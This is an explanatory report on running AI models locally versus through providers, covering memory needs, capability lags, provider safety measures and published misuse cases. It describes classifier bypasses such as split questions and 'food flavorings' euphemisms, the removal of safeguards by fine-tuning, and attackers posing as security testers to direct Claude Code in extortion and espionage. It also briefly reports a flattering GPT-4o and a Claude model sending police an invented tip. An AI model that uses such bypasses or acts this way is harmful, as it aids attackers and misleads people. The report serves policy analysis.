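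Software flaws can also expose private data. On May 5, 2026, Cyera disclosed an Ollama vulnerability called Bleeding Llama, which let an outsider copy parts of a server's memory with three web requests and no password. The memory could contain passwords for other services and other users' conversations. Ollama had released a corrected version on February 25, but it protected only the owners who installed it. People who run Ollama on their own laptop and keep the default setting are not exposed to strangers on the internet in this way. Those who want to reach it from elsewhere can put it behind a virtual private network or a login.

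### How much memory does a model need?

To run at a useful speed, a model's weights generally have to fit in the memory available to the chips that do the calculations. A model's size is usually given as its number of parameters, which for this purpose means its number of weights. The memory they take up is:

**bytes of memory = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8**

An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter takes up 4 GB (8 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte). At the same precision, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 GB, and a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 GB.

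Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each, which take four times as much memory as 4-bit weights. Quantization reduces the number of bits by rounding the weights, which loses some quality. Privacy International compares it to compressing a detailed picture into a smaller, less detailed one. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) found in *Intelligence per Watt* that a 4-billion-parameter model on an iPhone 16 Pro answered 42.5% of test questions correctly at 16 bits and 38% at 4 bits. But the 4-bit version took only 37 seconds per question, compared with 93 at 16 bits. Most people accept the trade-off, judging by the formats SentinelLABS saw, 72% of which were 4-bit.

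| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | A device that could hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB | iPhone 16 Pro, with 8 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | Ordinary laptop with 16 GB |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | High-end gaming graphics card with 32 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | Computer with 64 GB available to its graphics chip |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | Top MacBook Pro or Mac Studio with 128 GB |
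| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | Specialist workstation with 748 GB |

Model files are somewhat larger than the formula suggests. Privacy International lists a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 at 2.37 GB and a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 at 17.5 GB. At exactly 4 bits per parameter, they would be 2 GB and 15 GB. Both use about 4.7 bits per parameter because common "4-bit" formats store some weights more precisely. The model also needs memory for the conversation, so a long medical record or a large collection of code may not fit even when the weights do.

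Many newer models are divided into parts and use only a few of them for each word, an approach called mixture of experts. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, for example, has about 120 billion parameters but uses fewer than 20 billion at a time. This makes it fast enough for a desktop computer, but all 120 billion still have to fit in memory.

Better models have recently done more for local AI than bigger machines. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) compares the best open-weight models that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro in May 2024 and May 2026. The laptop had 128 GB of memory on both dates, but the best model's score on an index of AI capability rose from 10 to 47. Whittaker's remark that large language models are too big for a device is therefore out of date for expensive laptops. It is still fair for phones if she meant models that can do most of what people ask of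 ChatGPT.

### How far behind are local models?

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the best AI models with those that fit on a single top gaming graphics card costing under $2,500. The smaller models matched what the best models had achieved 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch cautioned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. This is still Epoch's latest estimate for consumer hardware.

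Epoch AI's scores from 2026 suggest a similar lag. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one number. A 35-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, released in February 2026, scored 144.9. At 4 bits it would need 17.5 GB of memory, little enough for a gaming card. The best models had reached about the same level roughly 11 months earlier, at the end of March 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6. The lag could easily be several months longer or shorter, because the uncertainty range for Qwen's score runs from 141 to 151, and Epoch tested a hosted copy that was probably less affected by quantization than a 4-bit copy would be.

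Without the memory limit, the gap is much smaller. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, slightly more than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made closed models profitable. But even the earlier Kimi K2 had a trillion parameters, and few homes have a computer with the 500 GB of memory needed to run it. A business can run one on its own servers and keep its prompts away from any AI provider, so it gives up less capability for privacy than an individual does.

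Models now improve a lot in a year. If the best models that run on a gaming card still lag the leading models by about 12 months, the best one in December 2026 roughly equals GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. GPT-5.2 scored about 154 on Epoch AI's index, while GPT-6 Astra, the leading model in September 2026, scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That difference of about 12 points is 1.5 times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

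### Which questions can a local model answer well?

Being a year behind matters a great deal for some tasks and hardly at all for others. Saad-Falcon and colleagues at Stanford University and the AI company Together AI tested this by giving about a million questions to more than 20 models, each with at most 20 billion parameters in use at a time. Half the questions were real prompts people had sent to ChatGPT. Most of the rest were reasoning problems in subjects such as mathematics and physics, and the remainder came from two sets of exam-style questions.

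On the reasoning problems and exams, the local model succeeded if its answer was correct. Everyday prompts often have no single correct answer, so another AI model compared each local answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model. The local model succeeded if its answer was at least as good.

The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 71.3% of the questions. The best local model would have succeeded on 23.2% in 2023 and 48.7% in 2024. The best of the local models succeeded on 88.9% of everyday prompts but only 64.9% of the reasoning problems. Creative writing and the humanities were among local models' strongest areas, and engineering was among their weakest. Current local models failed 95% of the time on the hardest reasoning problems.

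The paper's headline figure is higher, at 88.7%, but it counts a question as answered if any of the 20-odd models got it right. No user can achieve this, because they would need to have all of the models and know in advance which one to ask.

Even 71.3% may be too high an estimate for most people, since running GPT-OSS-120B took a Mac with 128 GB of memory. An 8-billion-parameter model that fits on an ordinary laptop succeeded on 57.5% of the questions. The test on everyday prompts was also fairly easy, because local answers only had to match those of Qwen3-235B, which was weaker than the best closed models even in 2025. An answer could pass and still be clearly worse than GPT-5's. These results are for models from October 2025, though, and local models have improved since.

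The main tests also used single questions, whereas much of the demand for AI now comes from agents that work through a task in many steps. As a check, the researchers tried 245 such tasks. The same open-weight model was only about 2 percentage points less accurate on a Mac than on a cluster of data-centre chips, but it took around 11 times as long. So running a model on a home computer mainly makes it slower, and the loss of quality comes from having to choose a model that fits on the computer.

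### Choosing between a private model and a better one

GPT-OSS-120B matched or beat the larger model on 88.9% of everyday healthcare prompts, so a good local model can probably tell the person with the blood test what the high value measures and suggest questions for the doctor. On graduate-level healthcare questions, GPT-OSS-120B was right only 48% of the time. If the result is unusual, or the person takes several medicines that might affect it, a stronger model is more likely to notice something important, but asking the doctor would be safer than relying on either model.

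A weak model's answers don't reliably show when a question is too hard for it. Local models are therefore best for work the user can check, such as summarising a letter they have in front of them, rewriting an email or producing a short program they can test. The extra capability of a hosted model matters more when an error would be serious and hard to spot.

The choice also depends on what would happen if the prompt leaked. EFF contrasts someone who has forgotten the plot of a television series with someone documenting human rights abuses. The first person loses little by using whichever chatbot is most convenient. The second may endanger witnesses by doing the same, and might reasonably accept slower, poorer answers to avoid that.

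Saad-Falcon and colleagues suggest software that sends easy questions to a local model and difficult ones to the cloud, which they estimate would cut energy use by 60 to 80%. For privacy, this is the wrong way to divide questions, because a difficult question may also be the most sensitive. Users cannot take back a prompt they have sent, so it makes more sense to try the local model first with anything private. If the answer isn't good enough, they can then send the question to a stronger model, perhaps after removing their name and other identifying details.

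This advice is least helpful to people whose questions are both very sensitive and very difficult, such as a whistleblower trying to trace fraud through thousands of pages of accounts. A model on the whistleblower's laptop may miss the fraud, but sending the accounts to an ordinary hosted service may expose the whistleblower. People in this position have the most to gain from a verifiable cloud, if its protections work.

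## Which safety measures depend on the provider keeping the model?

The safety measures that a provider gives up when it releases a model's weights differ in what information they require from users. Some work only if the provider's software or staff can read the prompt. Others depend on knowing who sent it, and a few require only that the provider has the weights and users do not. A service that hides prompts from its operator may therefore still be able to limit its users or withdraw a model.

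### Structured access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, made the argument for hosting that later writers have built on. At the time, AI developers who worried about misuse were mostly debating which models and code to publish. Shevlane pointed out that a model is information that people can copy and share, but also a tool they can use without having the files. A developer can therefore keep the files and let people use the model within limits.

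Publishing only part of the information needed to run a model tends to fail, because users end up with either too little to run it or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT was often offensive, so they released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. This left some people unable to use the chatbot, but anyone who found replacement code online had a working version that could still produce offensive text.

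Structured access combines two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use a model and for what. When OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, for example, it allowed keyword extraction, banned spam and decided case by case whether to allow social media posts. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the model to escape those rules.

Shevlane also considered putting these controls on a copy that runs on the user's hardware. The developer could require a licence key, encrypt the weights or design the model so that further training ruins it. Shevlane called this "an uphill struggle". Even with these controls, the developer would have no direct way to see how people used the model.

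The argument has changed little since. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast hosted models, whose developers can check who their customers are and enforce a usage policy, with open-weight models, which nobody can monitor centrally. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, agree, although several of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) applies the idea to computer security, arguing that many defenders should get advanced capabilities but that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

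Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access gives AI companies too much power, and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. Shevlane also argued that handing everyone a copy lets each person use the model but gives them no say in how others use it. Doing so may also help the powerful most, since an employee cannot turn a workplace surveillance system on the boss. These replies are reasonable, but the first depends on somebody creating such rules, and companies still make most decisions about access themselves. Shevlane left for later work the question of how a provider can respect users' privacy while monitoring what they do.

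### What each measure needs

A safety classifier has to read the prompt, the answer or both, but the provider can run it without knowing who wrote the prompt or keeping the text afterwards. Anthropic lets some business customers use its strongest models without having their prompts stored, and its *Covered Models* says that classifiers still check this traffic in real time. When a classifier flags a request, the provider can block it, slow it down or send it to a different model, as OpenAI does with some requests that might involve hacking.

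Classifiers work better when they see more of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers got past an earlier Anthropic system that checked prompts and answers separately. Some scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a long computer program and told the model to reassemble them. Others had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so the answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question. Anthropic's researchers then built a classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt, which roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses. They also use small classifiers called probes, which look for signs of harm in the model's internal calculations while it is answering and can be used only by whoever runs the model.

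To compare activity across sessions and accounts, a provider has to keep the text of conversations, or some record drawn from it, and know which requests came from the same user. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Any one version might look like a clumsy but ordinary question. The provider needs the same records to catch a long spying or extortion campaign.

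Identity checks help when a provider cannot tell from the text whether a request is legitimate. A company testing its own network and a criminal attacking someone else's may ask for the same code. Daybreak is OpenAI's access programme for people who do security work. In its Blue tier, some models refuse fewer requests. The Red tier, for approved organisations, adds specialised hacking models. Individuals applying for Blue must verify their identity and protect their account with a physical security key, which makes a stolen password less useful. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the process includes a government ID check.

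Providers want to monitor the people they give the most dangerous tools to, since a verified user may still misuse them. Checking someone's identity doesn't in itself require looking at their prompts, but Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also requires data retention and human review of automated flags by default, with exceptions for some customers. OpenAI's more permissive models may also come with limits on zero data retention (ZDR), according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

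A rate limit caps the number of requests a user can make in a given time. To enforce it, the provider only has to count the requests from each account number. Rate limits slow down attackers who try hundreds of prompts, and Shevlane notes that they also make it harder to copy a model by training another one on its answers.

Bans need the same ability to recognise an account. They work better with stronger identification, because someone who can open a new account with another email address will soon be back. A provider can enforce a ban without reading anything users write, but it usually bans people for something they wrote.

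A provider can repair a faulty safeguard by retraining the model, returning to an earlier version or installing a better classifier. These repairs require control of the model, but the provider may learn about the fault from outside testers instead of from users' conversations. A repaired classifier still has to read prompts. Withdrawing a model from everyone doesn't require access to users' conversations or identities.

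| Measure | Does it need to read content? | Does it need to know the user's identity? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | Yes, while the model answers | No |
| Comparison across sessions and accounts | Yes, and the provider must keep the text or a record drawn from it | Yes, enough to link a user's requests |
| Identity checks for sensitive uses | No, though providers often add monitoring | Yes, often including legal identity |
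| Rate limits | No | Only enough to recognise the account |
| Bans | Not to enforce them, but usually to justify them | Enough to recognise the account, and more to keep the person out |
| Repair of a faulty safeguard | Not to install it, though a repaired classifier reads prompts | No |
| Withdrawal of a model | No | Only if some users are to keep access |

Every measure in the table also depends on the provider controlling the only usable copies of the weights. That control is all the provider needs to withdraw the model or repair the model itself.

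### Why do providers want stored text and human reviewers?

Suppose a provider handles a million conversations, 10 of them harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

**true alerts = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5**

**false alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000**

About 1 alert in 100 is genuine, even though the classifier is right about 99.9% of harmless conversations. If each conversation came from a different person and the provider banned everyone flagged, it would ban about 1,000 innocent people along with 9 or 10 attackers.

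Real systems have improved. Cunningham and colleagues tested a classifier system for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on Anthropic's live traffic. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. That would mean 500 alerts per million exchanges instead of 3,800. If harmful requests were as rare as in the example, nearly all of the 500 would still be false alarms.

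The harm from a false alert depends on what the provider does next. If software blocks an answer, the user may still be able to get one by rephrasing the question. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some hacking-related requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A provider needs better evidence than this to ban a user, which it can get by having someone read the conversation or by looking at the user's other requests.

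More requests can provide stronger evidence. Suppose one request in ten from an attacker looks suspicious, compared with one in a hundred from other users. A suspicious request is ten times as likely if the user is an attacker, so it multiplies the odds of an attack by 10. A request that looks innocent is slightly less likely if the user is an attacker, and multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.91. If an account sends thirty requests and three look suspicious, the odds change by:

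**(0.1 ÷ 0.01)³ × (0.9 ÷ 0.99)²⁷ ≈ 76**

If the odds that an account belongs to an attacker were 1 in 100,000, they are now about 1 in 1,300. This is a much stronger reason for concern than a single suspicious request, but the user is still almost certainly innocent. The table shows what happens if the provider sees more requests and the same proportion look suspicious.

| Requests seen | Suspicious requests | The odds of an attack multiply by | Odds that the user is an attacker |
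|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 30 | 3 | 76 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 60 | 6 | 5,800 | 1 in 17 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.9 million | 19 to 1 in favour |

After a hundred requests, the provider can be fairly confident that an account belongs to an attacker, even though no single request is more incriminating than before. This is a strong reason to keep records for weeks, and also a reason to link accounts. If an attacker divides the thirty requests equally among three accounts, with one suspicious request in each, the evidence from any one account multiplies the odds that it belongs to an attacker by only about 4.

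The calculation assumes that requests are independent, so the table overstates how quickly the provider can build up evidence of misuse. A novelist working on a poisoning scene may ask ten suspicious questions in an afternoon, all for the same innocent reason, and the tenth adds little evidence to the first. Even after a long run of alerts, a person may still need to work out what they mean.

The provider could do this calculation without storing any text, because it needs only the number of requests and flags for each account. But a count cannot show whether the flagged questions came from a novelist, and the provider cannot recheck deleted text when it discovers a new way around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that keeping prompts from its strongest models for 30 days helps the company study and counter such methods. By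 default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

A more precise classifier would reduce the need for all this. If only one ordinary request in 10,000 looked suspicious, instead of one in a hundred, three suspicious requests in thirty would bring the odds to nearly 600 to 1 in favour of an attack. A classifier may be able to reach that precision for requests that almost nobody makes innocently, such as detailed instructions for producing a nerve agent. This is much harder in computer security, because defenders look for the same flaws as attackers.

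### What changes once users have the weights?

The classifiers that check prompts and answers are usually separate from the model, so even if a developer publishes them together, anyone who runs the model at home can leave the classifiers out. Rate limits and bans also stop working, because requests no longer pass through the developer's servers. If another company hosts an open-weight model, it can check prompts and ban users on its own service, but a banned user can switch hosts or download the weights.

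Safeguards within the model last somewhat longer. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a downloaded model usually keeps refusing them until someone trains it not to. Tse and colleagues note that a small number of harmful examples can be enough, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write them. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Most users don't need the skill to do this, because one capable team can publish a modified model for others to download. Training a model for a harmless purpose can also accidentally weaken its refusals.

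Researchers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from finished models, a process called unlearning. But Tse and colleagues report that further training on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone some of the best methods. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better, because the model never learns it and further training has nothing to restore. This safeguard needs no monitoring and remains in every copy of the model.

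Even if a model's training data is filtered, someone can still give the model a dangerous document to work from. Casper and colleagues describe studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, but also an ineffective attempt with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. Nobody yet knows how well filtering can work for hacking, since removing what attackers need may also remove what defenders need.

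OpenAI hosts some models and publishes the weights of others. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version without users having to do anything. In August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million downloads a month from a single site. If that model had a serious fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone use it.

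Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but a developer can delay it. Z.AI first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then gave more people access through its own servers, and only then released the weights. This gives the developer time to find problems while it can still correct them for everyone. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a similar approach, in which developers would tie each release to specific safety tests and withhold any model they could not release safely.

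The decision to publish a model's weights matters more as open-weight models get closer to the best closed ones in capability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2025 tests, in which gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats.

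Customers can sometimes tamper with a model even when the provider keeps the weights. Some providers let customers train a hosted model further on their own examples, and researchers have used such services to remove safeguards from closed models. A provider that offers this has to check what customers are training the model to do, which usually means reading their training data.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

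Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) noted that the models had been out for only three days.

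Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the order was not meant to exclude. When a provider withdraws a model, it needs to know who its users are only if some of them will keep access. Collecting passports from every user would have made a narrower withdrawal possible, but it would have reduced their privacy.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked this method more than 99% of the time and sent blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on June 30,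 and the public got Fable 5 back on July 1, with the new classifier in place for everyone.

The models were out of public use within hours of the order, and the repair did not require millions of people to install an update. If the flaw had been as dangerous as the government feared, this would have been a strong example of why a provider should keep the weights.

But Anthropic disputed the danger. It said the original order gave no details of the security concern, and that the bypass involved only routine defensive work that several weaker models could also do. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but it says researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through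 a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It warned that recalling models over such narrow flaws would stop nearly all launches of leading models if the same standard applied to every company.

A local model would have kept working in two cases where users of hosted models lost access. People who relied on Fable 5 went 19 days without it and had no say in the decision. Users can also lose access because of a provider's mistake, as when OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after finding a technical fault in its verification process. OpenAI apologised, but they had to apply again with no guarantee of approval.

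When Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese open-weight developer Moonshot AI, also found them. The US government could make Anthropic switch off Fable 5, but it has no comparable way to switch off a model people have already downloaded.

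## What has provider monitoring caught and missed, and do downloadable models undo its value?

AI companies have caught hackers, extortionists and propagandists using their models, and have published accounts of some of these cases. In the best-known cases, the company intervened only after the harm had begun. Someone who wants to misuse AI can also download a model and run it where no provider will notice, which is the strongest objection to relying on monitoring.

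### Hackers who used Claude

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it secret. According to the report, the attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude Code helped break into networks, sorted the stolen records and drafted ransom notes, some demanding more than $500,000. The criminal had given it standing instructions that described the work as authorised security testing.

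Anthropic banned the accounts and shared technical details with partners, but has not explained how it first noticed them. It then began developing a classifier and another detection method so that its routine checks would catch similar activity. This suggests that those checks could not reliably catch it before.

The following month, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the attackers divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and told Claude that they worked for security companies testing their clients' defences. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimates that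 Claude did 80 to 90% of the rest, at times making several requests a second.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, which supports the argument for comparing requests over time. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning the organisations affected. The attackers had already broken into a handful of their targets. Claude's mistakes had also hindered them, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

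Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that other security teams could look for in their records, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers. No one else has published evidence for its count of the break-ins, its estimate of Claude's share of the work or its attribution to China. Anthropic had some reason to exaggerate, since the story made Claude look capable and the company look vigilant, but it also had to admit that a foreign government had used its product for spying.

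Some later cases are easier to check. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The attackers copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic published technical indicators this time, and its attribution agrees with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. Microsoft had already described one of the group's methods, which used hotel Wi-Fi to deliver malware. Outsiders could therefore see the operation, although only Anthropic could see how much of the work Claude did.

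The same report shows how attackers can get around identity checks. Criminals suspected of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole companies' API keys, which let software use a paid AI account. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Knowing the customer's identity would not have helped Anthropic much, because the customer was a victim of the theft.

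Attacks can also finish before anyone reviews an alert. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A ban two days later would have been too late for those companies, though it might have protected later targets.

### Russian and Iranian influence campaigns

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of accounts, one Russian and one Iranian. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian campaign Dark Clark and the Iranian one Bogus Bylines.

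The Russian operators controlled a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. The operators' main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents, and that some of their false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials. But much of what the centre published seemed to be the employees' own research.

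The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. These reports described the whole campaign, so OpenAI learned about activities that had not involved its models. In NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, says this shortcut "helped get them caught". OpenAI has good reason to value this access, but it gets the same access when an honest employee drafts a confidential report in ChatGPT.

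In one report, the operators claimed to have impersonated an education office in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. NPR found Peruvian and Polish news stories about one such event, and the Polish story drew a response from a member of the European Parliament. OpenAI rated the campaign Category 5 on a six-point scale of how far influence operations spread, the first time it had given that rating to an operation it disrupted. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) includes OpenAI's warning that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

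The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI identified nearly 100 articles on about a dozen sites. The first appeared in July 2025, 15 months before OpenAI announced that it had banned the accounts. Outsiders can check this part of the story because the articles are public. According to NPR, NBC News found at least 21 of them on one site, the Middle East Monitor. Banning the accounts did not remove the articles. The Middle East Monitor took down the fake authors' pages, but one persona's posts on the American site Daily Kos were still up when NPR published its story.

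Neither group was supposed to have access. OpenAI blocks users in Russia, so the Russian operators used virtual private networks to hide their location, and the Iranians did the same. This was not the first such front organisation. In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that had promoted a different think tank. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that researchers said the think tank had falsely claimed them as affiliates.

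By October 2025, OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks in under two years. Nimmo (2025), writing for OpenAI, observes that such groups mostly add AI to old methods to work faster and do not gain new offensive abilities. If so, losing an account slows down a propagandist, who can still continue the campaign without it.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse-detection systems identified the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that the account was flagged for "furtherance of violent activities". About a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical account by the law firm Edelson based on press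 reports. The company's leaders decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed two members of her family at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a local secondary school before killing herself, DW reported.

OpenAI's policy at the time was to tell the police only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. Cheng and Jones report that OpenAI said it could not identify credible or imminent planning. The company also argued that referring people too often could cause distress, for instance if officers arrived unannounced at a young person's home.

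Van Rootselaar still had access to ChatGPT after the ban because she had a second account, CP24 (2026) reported. OpenAI said in a letter after the attack that under its revised rules it would have referred the first account to the police. Sam Altman apologised. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "grossly insufficient" and argued that AI companies cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds. He wants a national standard for when they must report.

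Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack, which came eight months after the ban. The police said afterwards that they had visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had once seized guns there, which they later returned. Given that history, a warning from OpenAI might have led them to act, or only to make one more visit with no lasting result. Van Rootselaar had also used Roblox's software to make a game about shooting people in a mall, another possible warning sign. Roblox removed the game the day after the attack.

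OpenAI's detection software worked in this case, and people read what it flagged. The company then applied a threshold that it later decided was too high, which more monitoring would not have corrected.

### When should a provider tell the police?

OpenAI set out its new approach in April 2026. It still looks for an imminent and credible risk to others, but no longer requires a user to state a target, a method and a time. Trained staff review the automated flags, and mental-health and behavioural experts advise on difficult cases.

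On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and said these were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out how little one can conclude from this figure. OpenAI did not say how many referrals it had made in earlier quarters. Nor did it say which countries received the 200, how many led to an arrest, or how many users or conversations they came from. An increase could mean that OpenAI had found a larger number of dangerous people, lowered its threshold for referrals, or gained more users.

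OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, plus 28 emergency requests. OpenAI therefore volunteered information about possible violence more often in three months than governments asked for content in the previous six months. OpenAI also made 126,597 child safety reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find, but OpenAI decides for itself when to report a threat of violence.

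To support its claim about violent plots, OpenAI linked to news reports of two cases. One concerned a farmer in Brazil, aged 36, who had allegedly written to ChatGPT for two months about killing his son, who was eight, and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody, with a court-imposed monitoring bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt. If those dates are right, he was arrested around June 20, so this referral cannot be one of the 200 that OpenAI counted from July onwards.

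The Brazilian case illustrates the argument for referrals. If the accusation is true, closing the man's account would not have protected his son, and it would have ended OpenAI's only view of what he was planning. Many US states require or allow therapists to break confidentiality to protect someone a patient threatens to harm, and people now tell chatbots things they might once have told only a therapist.

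But unlike a therapist, who usually knows the patient, a reviewer at OpenAI has only text. The user may be writing fiction, venting after an argument or describing unwanted thoughts that frighten them. The police may see even less. The farmer's lawyer says OpenAI handed over the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies, which could show whether the chatbot had encouraged him or whether he was using it to make up a story.

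A mistaken referral to the police can get an innocent person jailed, or bring armed officers to the home of someone in a mental-health crisis. People who fear being reported may stop talking about violent thoughts, including some whom a conversation might have calmed. The danger also varies by country, since some governments would treat a planned protest as a threat. OpenAI is under pressure to refer too many people, because a missed killer becomes international news, while few people hear about a teenager whom the police questioned needlessly.

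Referrals seem justified when a user describes a serious plan against a real person and a trained reviewer has read the whole conversation. Nobody can tell from a total whether OpenAI keeps to such cases. The company has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to include the number of referrals by country. The most useful figures would be how many people reviewers considered for referral, how many they referred, and how often the police then found a real threat.

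### What the published cases cannot show

The published cases leave out misuse that providers never found, and some came to light through outside sources. Anthropic found many accounts belonging to North Koreans who had fraudulently obtained remote jobs, but its search began with public reporting and information from partners. An attacker used Claude agents against South Korean banks, and according to Bot Mutiny, researchers found records of the attacker's Claude Code sessions in folders left open on the internet. Anthropic can also be slow to notice what its own models do. During a test, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide, and the police complained that the company had taken two months to detect and report it.

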